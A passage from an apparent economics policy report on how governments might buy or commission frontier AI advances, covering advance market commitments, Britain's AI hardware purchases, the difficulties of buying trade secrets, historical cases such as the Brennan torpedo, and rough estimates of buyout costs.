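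Defenders reply that the donors were paying for factories as well as doses. A company that has finished its research for rich countries may still not build a plant to supply poor ones, and a price that only covers the running costs of an existing plant will not pay for a new one. The Serum Institute's price is also an imperfect guide to what GSK and Pfizer needed ten years earlier, because the Institute had lower costs and received grants towards development.

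Others complained that companies supplied too few doses. The first two contracts covered 60 million doses a year, less than a third of the target, and shortages delayed some countries' vaccination programmes. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the one about price, since a lower price would have given companies even less reason to expand production. The donors might have done better to spend some of the $1.5 billion directly on factories, but they would then have lost that money if a vaccine had failed.

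### Near and distant technologies

According to Kremer and colleagues, the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far the product has been developed. When the research is nearly finished, donors mainly need to persuade companies to build capacity, and a simple subsidy per unit does this badly. If the $225 million in the pneumococcal example were available regardless of factory size, a company making 30 million doses a year would collect all of it in just over two years. A company making 10 million would collect the same amount in a little over six years, with a factory that cost less to build. Linking each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises removes the advantage of building a small factory.

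For a distant product, the donors also have to pay for the risk of failure. A company that must spend $400 million on research, with one chance in five of success, needs to earn $2 billion above its production costs if it succeeds. The donors also know less about what will prove possible, so they may set the standard so high that no one tries, or so low that they have to buy something hardly worth using. One solution is to let an independent committee relax the standard but not tighten it, so that the buyer can't raise it after companies have invested.

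A long-term commitment may also have to survive several changes of government. CGD notes that only a handful of commitments have followed the pneumococcal one, because they are expensive and slow to design and few institutions can run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, standardise contracts and arrange independent tests.

Carbon removal is an example of a less mature technology. Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe and unrelated to frontier AI, has committed $1.8 billion to buying permanent carbon removal. It makes small early purchases from many companies and signs larger contracts with those whose methods look ready to grow. This lets the group try several approaches without guessing in advance which will be cheapest.

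### Paying more than one supplier

Many prizes go only to whoever finishes first, but CGD describes an advance market commitment as open to any supplier that meets the requirements. A company that finishes second can therefore still earn something, though how much depends on the rules.

Suppose a fund will subsidise 200 million units and each of two suppliers can deliver 50 million a year. If the fund pays for units as they arrive and the second supplier starts delivering a year after the first, the first sells 50 million alone and the two split the other 150 million. The table compares paying on delivery with a prize for the first to finish and with a fund that reserves half its money for each supplier.

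| Second supplier's delay | Its share of a first-past-the-post prize | Its share of an open fund | Its share if the fund reserves half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | None | 37.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 years | None | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 years | None | None | 50 percent |

An open fund can still produce a race, because a supplier with a long enough lead takes all the money. Reserving shares of the fund for later suppliers makes a company's chance of winning the commercial reward depend less on arriving first. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment awarded contracts in several rounds, so part of the fund was still available when the Serum Institute's vaccine was ready.

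The disadvantage is that the donors may pay for the same research twice. If two companies each need to recover $400 million, the fund must provide $800 million above production costs. In return, the buyers get a second source of supply and some competition on quality. The rule also affects only the money in the fund, so an AI laboratory that expected most of its income from private customers would still have a strong reason to reach them first.

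### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British government made an advance market commitment for AI hardware, offering to spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers. The chips were for inference, which means running trained AI models. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the AI minister said the government would act as a "first customer" once companies reached a performance benchmark (Narayan, 2025). Smyth and Heikkilä (2025) report in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that ministers modelled the promise on Britain's purchases of Covid vaccines, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, accepted that £100 million sounded small.

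In June 2026 the government raised the commitment to £150 million and said it would award the money that summer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) made this commitment part of a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, a public computing service. The plan set aside a further £250 million for more specialised chips later.

The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* required only that the hardware outperform the current state of the art, and gave no figures for speed, cost or energy use. Companies may have received more detail in private, but an outside investor could not have used the announcement to judge whether a particular chip would qualify. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) also found it unclear who the money was for, since the government referred to "innovative startups and British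 firms" without explaining whether these were separate groups.

The award came in December instead of the summer. On 6 December 2026 the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Lumai will supply its Iris servers, which do some of their calculations with light. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) reports that the government has not disclosed how it will divide the money.

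Nothing has been delivered yet. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice seeking a site for the supercomputer, gives an expected start date of early 2028 for the new hardware and a power requirement of up to 10 megawatts. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published two days after the award, counts the contracts as investment "delivered" but reports no chips in use. It will therefore be at least a year before anyone can compare the hardware's performance with what was promised.

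It is also too early to say whether the commitment caused any invention. All three companies existed before the award, and Fractile raised more than £500 million in November 2026, over three times the combined value of the three contracts. The promise of a public customer may have helped attract that money, but investors had other reasons to want a stake in AI chips. The state also owns shares in Fractile and OLIX, so it gains as an investor when it buys from them as a customer. An independent test of the hardware would help keep those two interests separate.

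Under the contracts, the government buys machines, but the designs stay private. Buying some of Lumai's servers does not give rivals the right to copy its optical processor. The companies also remain free to sell to anyone, because the policy is meant to help British firms win customers in a global market, according to Narayan's letter. The public gains access to the computing power through the AI Research Resource, which researchers, small businesses and public bodies can use free of charge. The government decides how to allocate time on it.

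### A commitment for an AI system

A government could write a contract with stricter terms. Suppose it wants an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in the software that hospitals and water companies use. The system would cost £400 million to develop and 80 pence to run for each task. Public agencies would pay £1 a task, and a fund would add £2.50 on each of the first 200 million tasks. The developer would earn £2.70 a task above its running costs, or £540 million on those tasks, and would have to keep the price at or below £1 afterwards.

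Britain already has a scheme that buys AI systems, but it isn't meant to replace exclusive ownership. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page offers up to £100 million to British start-ups and small firms that build new AI capabilities for public bodies, and describes the purchases as a step towards wider commercial sales. Requiring these firms to release their systems to everyone would leave them with less to sell.

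**Specification.** The contract could require the system to repair a given share of flaws in newly written test programs, with the same safeguards against gaming that a prize needs. The £1 contribution adds a test that a prize lacks, because agencies would stop paying for a system that scored well but broke their software. This would work only if agencies paid from their own budgets and could choose another product.

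**Quantity.** Health workers give vaccine doses to children, but anyone can invent tasks for an AI system. A dishonest developer could ask a friendly agency to run pointless tasks and secretly refund the £1 it pays for each. After paying to run the system, the developer would still keep £1.70 of the subsidy per task. The fund would need to audit the agencies' records and limit how many tasks each could claim.

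Open release makes use harder to count. Once other firms had the model weights, they could offer the service for little more than 80 pence, and the agencies would switch to them. The fund could instead pay the developer £2 for each task a public agency ran on the released model, whichever firm provided the service. Over 200 million tasks, that would repay the £400 million. Private users could run the model without reporting it, so the payments would cover only public use and leave out much of the system's social value.

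Access at a capped price is easier to measure because the developer runs every task. It would also let the developer keep exclusive ownership. A cap that covered only public agencies could leave a private hospital facing a monopoly price. Extending the cap to everyone would remove most of the deadweight loss, but competitors still could not study or modify the model.

A ten-year supply contract suits a vaccine much better than an AI model, which better systems can quickly make obsolete. Suppose agencies run 60 million tasks in the first six months, and that number then halves every six months as better systems replace the model. The total would never exceed 120 million tasks, and the developer would earn at most £324 million, which wouldn't cover its £400 million cost. For the developer to break even, the fund would have to add about £3.13 a task instead of £2.50.

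The government could guarantee to pay for a minimum number of tasks, but it might have to pay for a system no one wanted. It could also require the developer to keep the system up to date, but updates cost money, and each one would need a new test and, under an open-release contract, a new release. The price ceiling could become irrelevant if competitors brought the ordinary price below £1. A shorter contract with larger payments at the start would probably suit AI better, although it would give agencies less time to find out whether the system worked.

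A system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Under capped-price access, the developer can check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the system. It can't do either after an open release, so the safety tests would have to be done before release.

Those tests could bring back the hold-up problem. If ministers could reject a finished system as unsafe without having defined "safe" beforehand, they could threaten rejection to force the price down. If they had to pay regardless of the test results, the developer would have less reason to make the system safe. The contract could name an independent tester and set the pass mark in advance. It could also provide that a system safe enough for supervised use, but not for release, would go to agencies at the capped price, and that the developer would receive a smaller, pre-agreed payment.

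## Buying a secret instead of a patent

Kremer's auction works only for patented inventions. Frontier AI laboratories rely mainly on secrecy, so a government would usually be buying a secret that it could not read about beforehand and that a rival might discover soon afterward.

### What a patent gives a buyer

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. If it patented the method, the patent would have to describe it well enough for a skilled engineer to repeat it. The patent's numbered claims would define which procedures it covered, and the owner could stop a rival from using those procedures even if the rival had worked them out independently. A government could therefore read the patent to see what it covered, then buy it so that nobody risked being sued for infringing it.

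If the laboratory kept the method secret, the government would have only the laboratory's description of it. The two sides might later disagree about whether the sale included a useful setting or a way of cleaning the data. A rival who found the method independently could use it, publish it or offer it to the same government for less.

A secret is also harder to deliver than a patent. The owner of a patent transfers it by signing a document, but the seller of a secret has to copy the files and explain how to use them.

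### How much laboratories keep secret

In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Economic theory suggests that the largest advances are the least likely to appear in patents. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models an inventor whose patent would give only limited protection and help rivals imitate the invention. In the model, rivals do not imitate small inventions, and inventors protect large ones mainly through secrecy. The model is not specific to AI, but it fits an industry in which a competitor could use a training method published in a patent without the patent's owner finding out.

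Laboratories do hold some patents. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech announced the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license patents to one another. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) reports that SAIL had nine members, each paying $25,000 a year and no royalties. The licences cover AI foundation models, which are general-purpose models used to build other products, and the software for training and running them. They exclude hardware, user applications and versions of a model built for a particular field. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, calls SAIL a patent pool, but Scherer says it is not one because members pay no royalties. SAIL does not cover trade secrets.

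Scherer says the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. That probably overstates what they share, because the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) uses the figure for all the patent families its members have built up since 2019. Scherer also reports an analysis by the data company LexisNexis that estimates how much of each company's portfolio the licence would cover.

| Member | Share of its own patents covered | Share of all covered patents |
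| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 4.3 percent | 60.2 percent |
| Microsoft | 3 percent | 31.7 percent |
| Anthropic | 41.2 percent | 0.3 percent |

IBM contributes about 200 times as many covered patents as Anthropic, although Anthropic makes one of the leading models and IBM does not. Anthropic is young and some of its applications may still be unpublished, but the gap is too wide for patent counts to be a good guide to who is ahead. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined by April 2026.

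SAIL would also change who benefits from a buyout. If a government bought an Anthropic patent on a training method and released it, the other eight members would gain little, because they could already use the method in foundation models. Most of the benefit would go to companies outside SAIL, including Anthropic's closest rivals.

### Judging a secret before paying for it

A buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth until it has seen the idea, and by then it has little reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, trace it to the limits of contracts. A court can easily check whether a house has been transferred, but it may struggle to establish who told whom about an idea, especially if the buyer could plausibly have thought of it alone.

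The paradox is a much smaller problem for a finished model than for a training method. A government can test a model for weeks and learn how well it performs without seeing its weights. A training method may take only a few sentences to explain, and an expert who hears the explanation will still know the method if the government decides not to buy it.

The laboratory could still demonstrate the method without explaining it. It could train two small models on sealed machines, one with the method and one without, while government examiners chose the tests and measured the computing power used. If both models scored the same but the first needed half as much computing power, the examiners would know how much the method saved at that scale, but not whether it worked on a model a thousand times larger or how close competitors were to finding it.

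If the examiners needed to see the method itself, they could sign a confidentiality agreement. Anton and Yao note in a later paper that even without one, a court may find an "implied confidential relationship" and let the seller claim damages from a buyer who misuses what it learned. Examiners would be difficult to find because many of the people able to judge a frontier training method work for a laboratory or may want to.

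A seller could also demonstrate one model and deliver another. Escrow would prevent this. The laboratory would deposit the weights with a neutral agent, who would compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The government would deposit the purchase price with the same agent and test the deposited copy of the model through the agent. If the model passed, the agent would release the weights to the government and the money to the laboratory. The agent would need very good security, since it would hold the weights for a few weeks and a hostile government might want to steal them.

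In 1739, Britain bought a secret remedy after testing only its effects. Joanna Stephens had a remedy for bladder stones, which were usually treated with an agonising operation, and in 1738 she offered to publish the recipe for £5,000. A public subscription raised only £1,356 3s, so her supporters petitioned Parliament, according to *18th Century quack or medical pioneer?*, a history from the British Association of Urological Surgeons. A committee of 22 doctors, politicians and scientists examined four patients before and after treatment and declared them cured.

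The Act of Parliament promised Stephens the reward in return for "a proper discovery to be made by her" that the public could use, according to the heading of the recipe she published that June in *A full discovery of the medicines given by me Joanna Stephens*. She therefore had a legal promise of payment before she revealed the secret. The medicines contained egg shells, snails, soap, honey and various plants.

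Parliament's committee had only four patients to judge from, too few to show which patients the remedy would fail. Chemists later found that there are several kinds of bladder stone, and BAUS thinks the soap may have dissolved one kind. An AI model that passes a short series of tests could likewise fail in cases the tests didn't cover, although a buyer can run thousands of tests.

### Giving part of the secret away

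Anton and Yao show how a seller can prove the value of an idea that no property right protects. The seller discloses part of it for free and stakes some of their own money on the rest.

In their model, two companies are trying to develop the same product. A company earns a profit Π if it alone succeeds, and nothing if it fails or if both succeed. Let θ be a company's chance of success with the whole secret, and r its chance with only the part that the seller has given away to both. The company that buys the rest succeeds alone with probability θ(1 − r). If its rival buys the rest instead, it succeeds alone with probability r(1 − θ). The difference is θ − r, so each company will bid up to

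(θ − r) × Π.

Everything the seller reveals about the secret therefore lowers the price of the rest, but if the seller reveals nothing, buyers may think there is nothing to sell.

Suppose each company has a 20 percent chance of success without the secret and an 80 percent chance with all of it, and being the only company to succeed is worth $1 billion. The more money the seller can put at risk, the less of the secret they need to give away.

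| Money the seller can risk | Each company's chance after the free disclosure | Seller's expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 74 percent | $60 million |
| $100 million | 50 percent | $300 million |
| $200 million | 20 percent (nothing disclosed) | $600 million |

Under the contract in the middle row, the seller receives $900 million if the buyer alone succeeds and pays $100 million otherwise. The buyer has a 40 percent chance of succeeding alone, so the seller expects $300 million. A seller whose whole secret would raise the chance of success only to 60 percent could disclose the same amount and sign the same contract, but would expect $200 million. They could expect the same amount by disclosing less and being honest about what they had, so they gain nothing by bluffing.

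AI laboratories have far more money to put at risk than the poor inventors Anton and Yao study. But a government is usually the only buyer, so there may be no competing bid to push up the price. A government that planned to release the advance also could not base the payment on monopoly profits. It could instead pay most of the price only if an independent team used the method to train a model that reached an agreed score, and keep the laboratory's deposit if the team failed.

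### The threat to tell a rival

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, find that an inventor without money can sometimes reveal the whole secret before being paid and still expect a sizeable share of the invention's market value, even though the buyer could use the idea without paying.

Suppose the secret is worth $100 million to a company if no other company knows it, but only $30 million to each company if two know it. The inventor tells the first company, which could refuse to pay. But the inventor could then sell the secret to a second company for up to $30 million, which would reduce the first company's profit by $70 million. The first company does better to offer the inventor slightly more than $30 million, payable only if no competitor appears. Selling to the second company would then forfeit a payment larger than any that company could offer.

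This threat would not work on a government that planned to release the secret, because telling a rival would only start the release early. A government that wanted to keep the advance in public custody would have more to fear, as the US Navy did when it bought Federal's radio patents to keep them from Marconi. A laboratory dealing with a government that favours open release should therefore insist on a contract before it explains anything.

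### The Brennan torpedo

The British War Office bought a partly secret weapon in the 1880s and took several precautions. Louis Brennan had patented a torpedo in 1877 that an operator on shore could steer by pulling on two wires. He brought it to Britain in 1881, and a committee of army engineers reported favourably on the principle. When he was asked for a price in 1882, he named £100,000.

The torpedo was still imperfect, so the War Office did not commit to buying it. According to a March 1887 statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard, it paid Brennan £5,000 for the work he had already done and hired him for three years at £1,000 a year, plus expenses, to improve the design. An 1883 agreement gave the government the right to buy the torpedo before anyone else but left the price open. Brennan could call for a decision once he thought the torpedo was ready, and he did so in October 1886,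 after the government had spent three years testing it.

The final price was £110,000, of which the War Office paid £30,000 at once and the rest at £16,000 a year for five years (Hansard, 1890). The instalments gave Brennan a reason to keep helping after the sale. The War Office also employed him and his colleagues, which was a cheap way to keep knowledge that no document contained. Their three salaries came to £3,500 a year, about 3 percent of the purchase price. In 1894 the war secretary told Parliament that the army could make the torpedo without them but would lose their "inventive ability", which had already greatly improved the weapon since its adoption (Hansard).

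Members of Parliament doubted that the secret would last. In the 1887 debate, Sir William Crossman, a former army engineer, argued that foreign engineers could work out the details once they knew the principle. He would have preferred to pay Brennan a royalty. Another member, Henry Labouchere, asked who could guarantee that no one would invent a better torpedo the following year.

Crossman's fear soon looked reasonable, because in June and July 1887 the journal *Engineering* published a two-part description of the torpedo. The war secretary answered that he did not know the secret but had been assured that the articles contained nothing "which may not have been derived from information open to the public", according to a catalogue entry for *The Brennan torpedo*, a later article in the same journal. If he was right, either the articles had not revealed the real secret or the government had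 bought less of a secret than it thought. The army still used the torpedo in harbour defences until 1906, so the purchase was not wasted. By 1897 the government had spent £265,320 on the weapon, well over twice the price of the invention (Hansard).

### Checking what arrives

A government buying an AI advance would have to check several deliveries, and some are much easier to check than others.

The weights are the simplest to verify. The buyer can compare the file's hash with the one recorded in escrow, run the file on its own machines and repeat the original tests. Anton and Yao (2005) observe that if a contract could tie payment to the know-how actually transferred, the two sides would in effect have created a property right. Such a contract is possible for weights because a court can verify a hash. The laboratory might hold back a stronger, unannounced version, so the contract would need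 to cover every model trained before a certain date and require that the training records be open to audit. The laboratory could also keep a copy of the weights. This would not matter after an open release, but it would under public custody, and no inspection can prove that a copy does not exist.

The government's engineers could check the code by building and running all of it on clean machines without the laboratory's help. Missing parts would quickly cause errors. Slower code would be harder to spot, since the laboratory could deliver a working program without the changes that made it cheap to run. The contract should therefore specify speed and running cost as well as correct answers. Some of the code may belong to other companies, and the laboratory could not sell that part. The laboratory's engineers would also remember how the program worked after the sale and could write a better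 one.

A training recipe is the most expensive item to test. If a full training run costs $1 billion, repeating it could double the cost of the purchase. As with a prize, the government could test the recipe on smaller models. It might train them at 0.1 percent and 1 percent of the full cost, for $11 million in all, and compare their progress with the laboratory's records of runs at the same sizes. The laboratory could easily withhold the results of its failed experiments, which save a successor months of work, because the recipe would still work without them. It could also withhold which improvement it planned to try next.

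The government can check the training data against a list of files with a hash for each. This confirms that the listed files have arrived, but not that the list is complete. A better test is to train a small model on the delivered data and see whether it performs as expected from the laboratory's records. Privacy law and publishers' licences may prevent the laboratory from handing over some data, such as users' conversations, and the government would then need to know what was missing and how much it mattered. The laboratory would keep collecting new data from its customers after the sale.

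No one can inspect what employees know. The closest test is to have a team that has never worked at the laboratory make an improvement using only what was delivered, and to count how often they have to ask for help. The War Office dealt with this problem by continuing to pay the people who knew the secret. A government could similarly hold back part of the price until named engineers had spent a year training their successors. But the government could not make the engineers try hard, and they would take everything they had learned with them when they left.

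Given these differences, the government could pay for the weights on delivery, for the recipe after the small training runs succeeded, and for the staff's help at the end of the year. An escrow agent should hold the later payments from the start. Otherwise the government could stop paying the laboratory once it had what it wanted, as Eli Whitney's buyer did.

### How a secret loses value

Unlike a patent, which normally lasts twenty years, a secret lasts only until someone else has it. Suppose a training method earns its owner $100 million a month, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that a rival obtains it and ends those earnings. The secret will last ten months on average, so it is worth about $1 billion. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, it is worth half as much. If a purchase takes six months to negotiate, a rival has a 47 percent chance of obtaining the method before the deal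 is signed, assuming a 10 percent monthly risk.

Engineers in California can usually join a competitor because the state does not enforce most agreements that forbid it. They may take their general skills but not their employer's secrets, and the line between the two is often unclear. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. Anton, Greene and Yao find that heavier penalties for breaching confidentiality reduce the misuse of secrets by departing employees. They also note that stronger patents can make it harder to keep employees who have valuable know-how, because a patent makes it more profitable for them to start their own company.

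In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. A government that had bought OpenAI's method at the end of 2024 would have had it for only a few weeks before a version was available for free.

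The gap can be even shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, ten days earlier. A government that bought OpenAI's proof just before the release would have paid for a result that a competitor could soon publish too. This was a mathematical result, and a famous open problem gives everyone the same target, but laboratories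 also share many targets in training, such as lower computing costs and better performance on the same benchmarks.

If two laboratories independently found the same secret and the government bought and released one laboratory's version, the other laboratory would have nothing to sell.

A competitor can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. This requires access to the better model's answers, but not to its weights or training recipe. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

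Companies forbid unauthorised distillation in their terms of service but have trouble preventing it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which complicates the claim that R1 was an independent discovery. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

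A laboratory can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting how much each customer uses it, or not selling access at all, though not selling access also gives up the revenue that makes the advance valuable. A government considering a purchase should ask how long customers have had access, since competitors may already have copied part of what it would be buying.

### Taking a secret by law

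If a laboratory refused to sell its secret and the US government took it, the government might have to pay compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can extend to trade secrets.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell pesticides. The law let the agency use some of this data when it considered competitors' applications, and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this was a taking. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the Court's answer depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

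| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Was its later use or disclosure a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Explicit promise to protect designated trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto was not fully compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose data | No |

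On this reasoning, a law that forced a laboratory to publish a secret it had never agreed to share would probably be a taking. But the laboratory might not be able to stop the release, because the Court said that an owner cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. Arguing that the release mainly benefited competitors would not help either. A lower court accepted that argument from Monsanto, but the Supreme Court rejected it because Congress could reasonably see a public purpose in sparing later applicants from repeating the research.

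Compensation would be based on the secret's loss of market value, which is closer to its private value than to the social value that Kremer's markup is meant to approach. Compulsory purchase could therefore cost the government less than a voluntary buyout, but it would give laboratories a weaker incentive to develop the next advance. The court would also have to value a secret that might have stayed secret for only a few more months.

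For future advances, Congress could try to avoid paying. The Court found no taking of the data submitted after September 1978 because Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to apply. Congress might likewise make disclosure a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. The condition would need a rational connection to a legitimate government interest, and a laboratory could respond by selling only abroad, as the Court noted Monsanto could. The pesticide law mostly exposed safety data and gave manufacturing processes more protection. Requiring companies to hand over their weights or training recipes would go much further, and courts might not treat it the same.

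The ruling is also a partial answer to Arrow's paradox. A laboratory that shows its method to federal officials under an explicit legal promise of confidentiality has a claim for compensation if the government later publishes it. Without such a promise, it has much less protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose secrets without authorisation, but the Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submitted data. A laboratory should therefore get the promise in writing before the first demonstration and record everything it shows.

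## What a frontier AI advance would cost to buy

A government that bought a laboratory's newest model, or took it and owed compensation, would need a price for that model alone, but the market prices whole companies. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, for a record total of about $81 billion. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading and nearly $2.2 trillion on 3 December, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

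### One model and the company that made it

Investors in Anthropic are paying for many years of profits, most of which would have to come from models that do not exist yet. They are also paying for its staff, customers and access to computing power. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts the company's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion and notes that the prospectus could support either valuation in the title.

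Share prices also move too much to show what one model is worth. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to $1.75 trillion at the close, although its models had not changed. A model worth $15 billion would make up less than 1 percent of the company's value, and the afternoon's fall was seventeen times that amount. If economists used share prices to value an AI model, as they have done with drugs, they could therefore mistake ordinary price movements for the model's value.

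### A hypothetical purchase

A better starting point is what the laboratory earns from its lead. To use invented figures, suppose a new model puts a laboratory nine months ahead of its rivals. Suppose also that, after the cost of serving customers, the laboratory earns $20 billion a year more than it would if its model were only as good as its best rival's.

Ignoring interest, a nine-month lead worth $20 billion a year has a private value of $15 billion. At a markup of 2, the government would pay twice that, or $30 billion. If a laboratory takes a new lead every nine months and the government buys each one, it would make four purchases every three years, costing an average of $40 billion a year. That is a fifth of the $200 billion research budget that Congress currently manages, according to Schneier on Security.

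| Length of each lead | Price at a markup of 1 | Price at a markup of 2 | Price at a markup of 3.33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | $5 billion | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| 9 months | $15 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| 18 months | $30 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Cost per year, for any length | $20 billion | $40 billion | $67 billion |

The yearly cost does not depend on how long each lead lasts, because shorter leads are cheaper but the government has to buy more of them. Short leads are harder to buy in time, however. If testing and negotiation take six months, a three-month lead ends before the government can sign. A nine-month lead still has $5 billion of private value at signing, but the public gets the model only three months before rivals would have matched it.

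Regular purchases would also reduce the $20 billion in extra annual earnings, because customers who could run the previous leading model for little more than the cost of computing would pay less for the next one. If those earnings fell to $12 billion, buying at a markup of 2 would cost $24 billion a year instead of $40 billion. But each advance would still be worth as much to society, so the government would need a higher markup to pay its full social value. Kremer expected the same of regular buyouts of drug patents.

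The choice of markup matters more once we count the cost of raising taxes, assumed here to be 30 cents of damage to the rest of the economy for each dollar raised. If demand is a straight line, the deadweight loss is half the owner's profit, or $7.5 billion for each lead. Releasing every advance at the start of its lead would recover $10 billion a year.

| Markup | Payments per year | Damage from taxes | Deadweight loss recovered | Net gain |
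| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | −$2 billion |

On these assumptions, wider access justifies paying private value but not twice that. The second $20 billion a year would have to be justified by the additional research it produced, and it is not obvious that AI laboratories need the encouragement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Investors are already paying for more research than current sales can support. A modest markup over private value might still be needed to persuade the laboratories with the best models to sell.

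In Galasso and colleagues' model, when raising public money through taxes is expensive, the best policy leaves the price somewhat above cost, so that users pay part of the inventor's reward.

### Estimating value from sales

The example assumed a value of $20 billion, but a real government would have to estimate the figure, and the laboratory would want a high estimate. Guell and Fischbaum, whose plan for drug patents Kremer criticised, suggested selling a drug in a small test market and estimating its total value from the results. An inventor could defeat this by secretly boosting demand in the test market.

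*Prizes and Patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) studies when a government can rely on market information. In the model, an inventor can pay a fixed cost to develop a valuable product or pay nothing and submit a worthless one, and the government cannot tell the two products apart by itself. Any prize would then attract inventors who spend nothing, so the government does best to grant patents, all of the same length.

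Now suppose that competitors know how good the product is, or that sales reveal it. If the inventor cannot interfere with this information, prizes alone produce all the worthwhile research without monopoly pricing. The government could give the design to every manufacturer, let competition push the price down to cost, and base the prize on the number of units sold. But if the inventor can pay competitors unlimited secret bribes to exaggerate the product's quality, the information is useless and patents are best again. Chari and his co-authors admit that this last result may be too strong, since research subsidies seem to work in practice.

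When faking a model's success is possible but expensive, the best policy combines a prize with a period of exclusivity. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month while its owner has exclusive use of it. A cheat could make a worthless model look equally successful by spending $4 billion on fake sales. The government can offer a $4 billion prize without rewarding cheats, because they would spend as much as they won. An honest developer would need another $6 billion to recover its costs, which it could earn from six months of exclusive sales.

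| Cost of faking the sales | Largest safe prize | Months of exclusivity needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 10 |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | 6 |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | 2 |
| $10 billion or more | $10 billion | None |

Anything that deters cheating, such as audits and fines, therefore lets the government open the model sooner. This matters more for AI than for drugs. A six-month delay makes little difference over the life of a drug patent, but it would use up two-thirds of a nine-month lead in AI.

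Sales at a single price also do not show how much the keenest users would have paid. Galasso and colleagues solve this by varying the price slightly. The model that checks engineering drawings attracts 80,000 customers at its cost of $20. If the price rises to $21 and 1,000 of them leave, the government can draw a straight demand line through the two points. Demand on that line reaches zero at $100, so the customers' total surplus at cost is $3.2 million. The experiment causes a deadweight loss of only $500.

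The method extends to many other shapes of demand, but when the price change is small, chance can easily distort the estimate. Suppose 500 new customers arrive for unrelated reasons during the test, so the total falls by only 500. The estimated demand line then reaches zero at $180, and the estimated surplus doubles to $6.4 million. A government can reduce such errors by repeating the test many times or by changing the price more, though a larger change excludes more people while the test lasts.

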